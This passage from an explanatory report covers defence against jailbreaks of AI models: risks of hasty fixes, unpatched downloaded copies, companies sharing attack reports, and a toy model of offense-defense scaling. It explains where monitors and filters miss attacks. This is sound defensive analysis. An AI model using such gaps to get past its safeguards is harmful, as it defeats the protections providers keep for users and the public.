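Releasing fixes quickly has its own risks. If each fix wrongly blocks one harmless request in 10,000, a hundred fixes that block different requests would together block about 1% of harmless requests. A provider can test a fix on past harmless traffic first, but breaches continue during testing. A faulty fix also spreads as easily as a good one. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Releasing a fix to a small share of traffic first would limit such accidents but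 cause a short delay.

Some copies of a model never receive the fix. A provider can update a model on its own servers for everyone within minutes, but it can't update copies that people have downloaded, and those who want to misuse the model will keep the old version.

### Sharing attacks between companies

An attacker who has found a working prompt can try it on one provider after another. If the providers don't share what they find, each has to discover the attack for itself. Suppose ten providers face the same attack simultaneously, each takes 50 hours on average to notice it, and each is equally likely to notice in any given hour. The first will notice after about five hours on average. If it warns the others immediately, the average detection time falls by nine-tenths.

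The gain is smaller if all ten companies use similar monitors, because the monitors will tend to miss the same attacks. After a warning, each company still has to adapt its own filters, because different models fail on different wordings, but an example of the attack gives it something to train on.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies still have reasons not to share. Competitors can learn where a product is weak from a report of a working jailbreak, and a shared collection of jailbreaks would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

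Exchanging small details can link separate investigations, as the Hugging Face case shows. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, but Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations only on the 20th, when they compared credentials and found a match. By then the attack had been over for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Sharing wouldn't have fixed that, because a company can't pass on a warning if it hasn't recognised that the warning is important.

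### When attackers and defenders both grow

Attackers and defenders can both buy more AI, so it matters which side gains when both spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this with simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, further investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

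A small example shows why this can happen with software. Say a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share x of them, and the defender patches everything it finds in time. The attacker can use the flaws that only the attacker has found, which number

100 × x × (1 − x).

If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has nine to use. At 50% the attacker has 25, the maximum. At 90% it has nine again, and at 99% about one. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender, who eventually has no flaws left to patch.

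This supports OpenAI's advice that defenders should constantly use their own AI agents to attack their systems, but only if patches arrive before attackers use the flaws and the list of flaws is finite and not growing. Ordinary software meets the second condition only roughly, because every update can introduce new flaws.

Prompts are a harder case because nobody can list all the wordings that might get past a model, and blocking one family may leave countless others. If both sides have found only a tiny share, x stays close to zero and further growth on both sides helps the attacker. A provider can try to raise x by repairing whole families at once, as Peng and colleagues did. It can also shorten the list by removing permissions the agent doesn't need.
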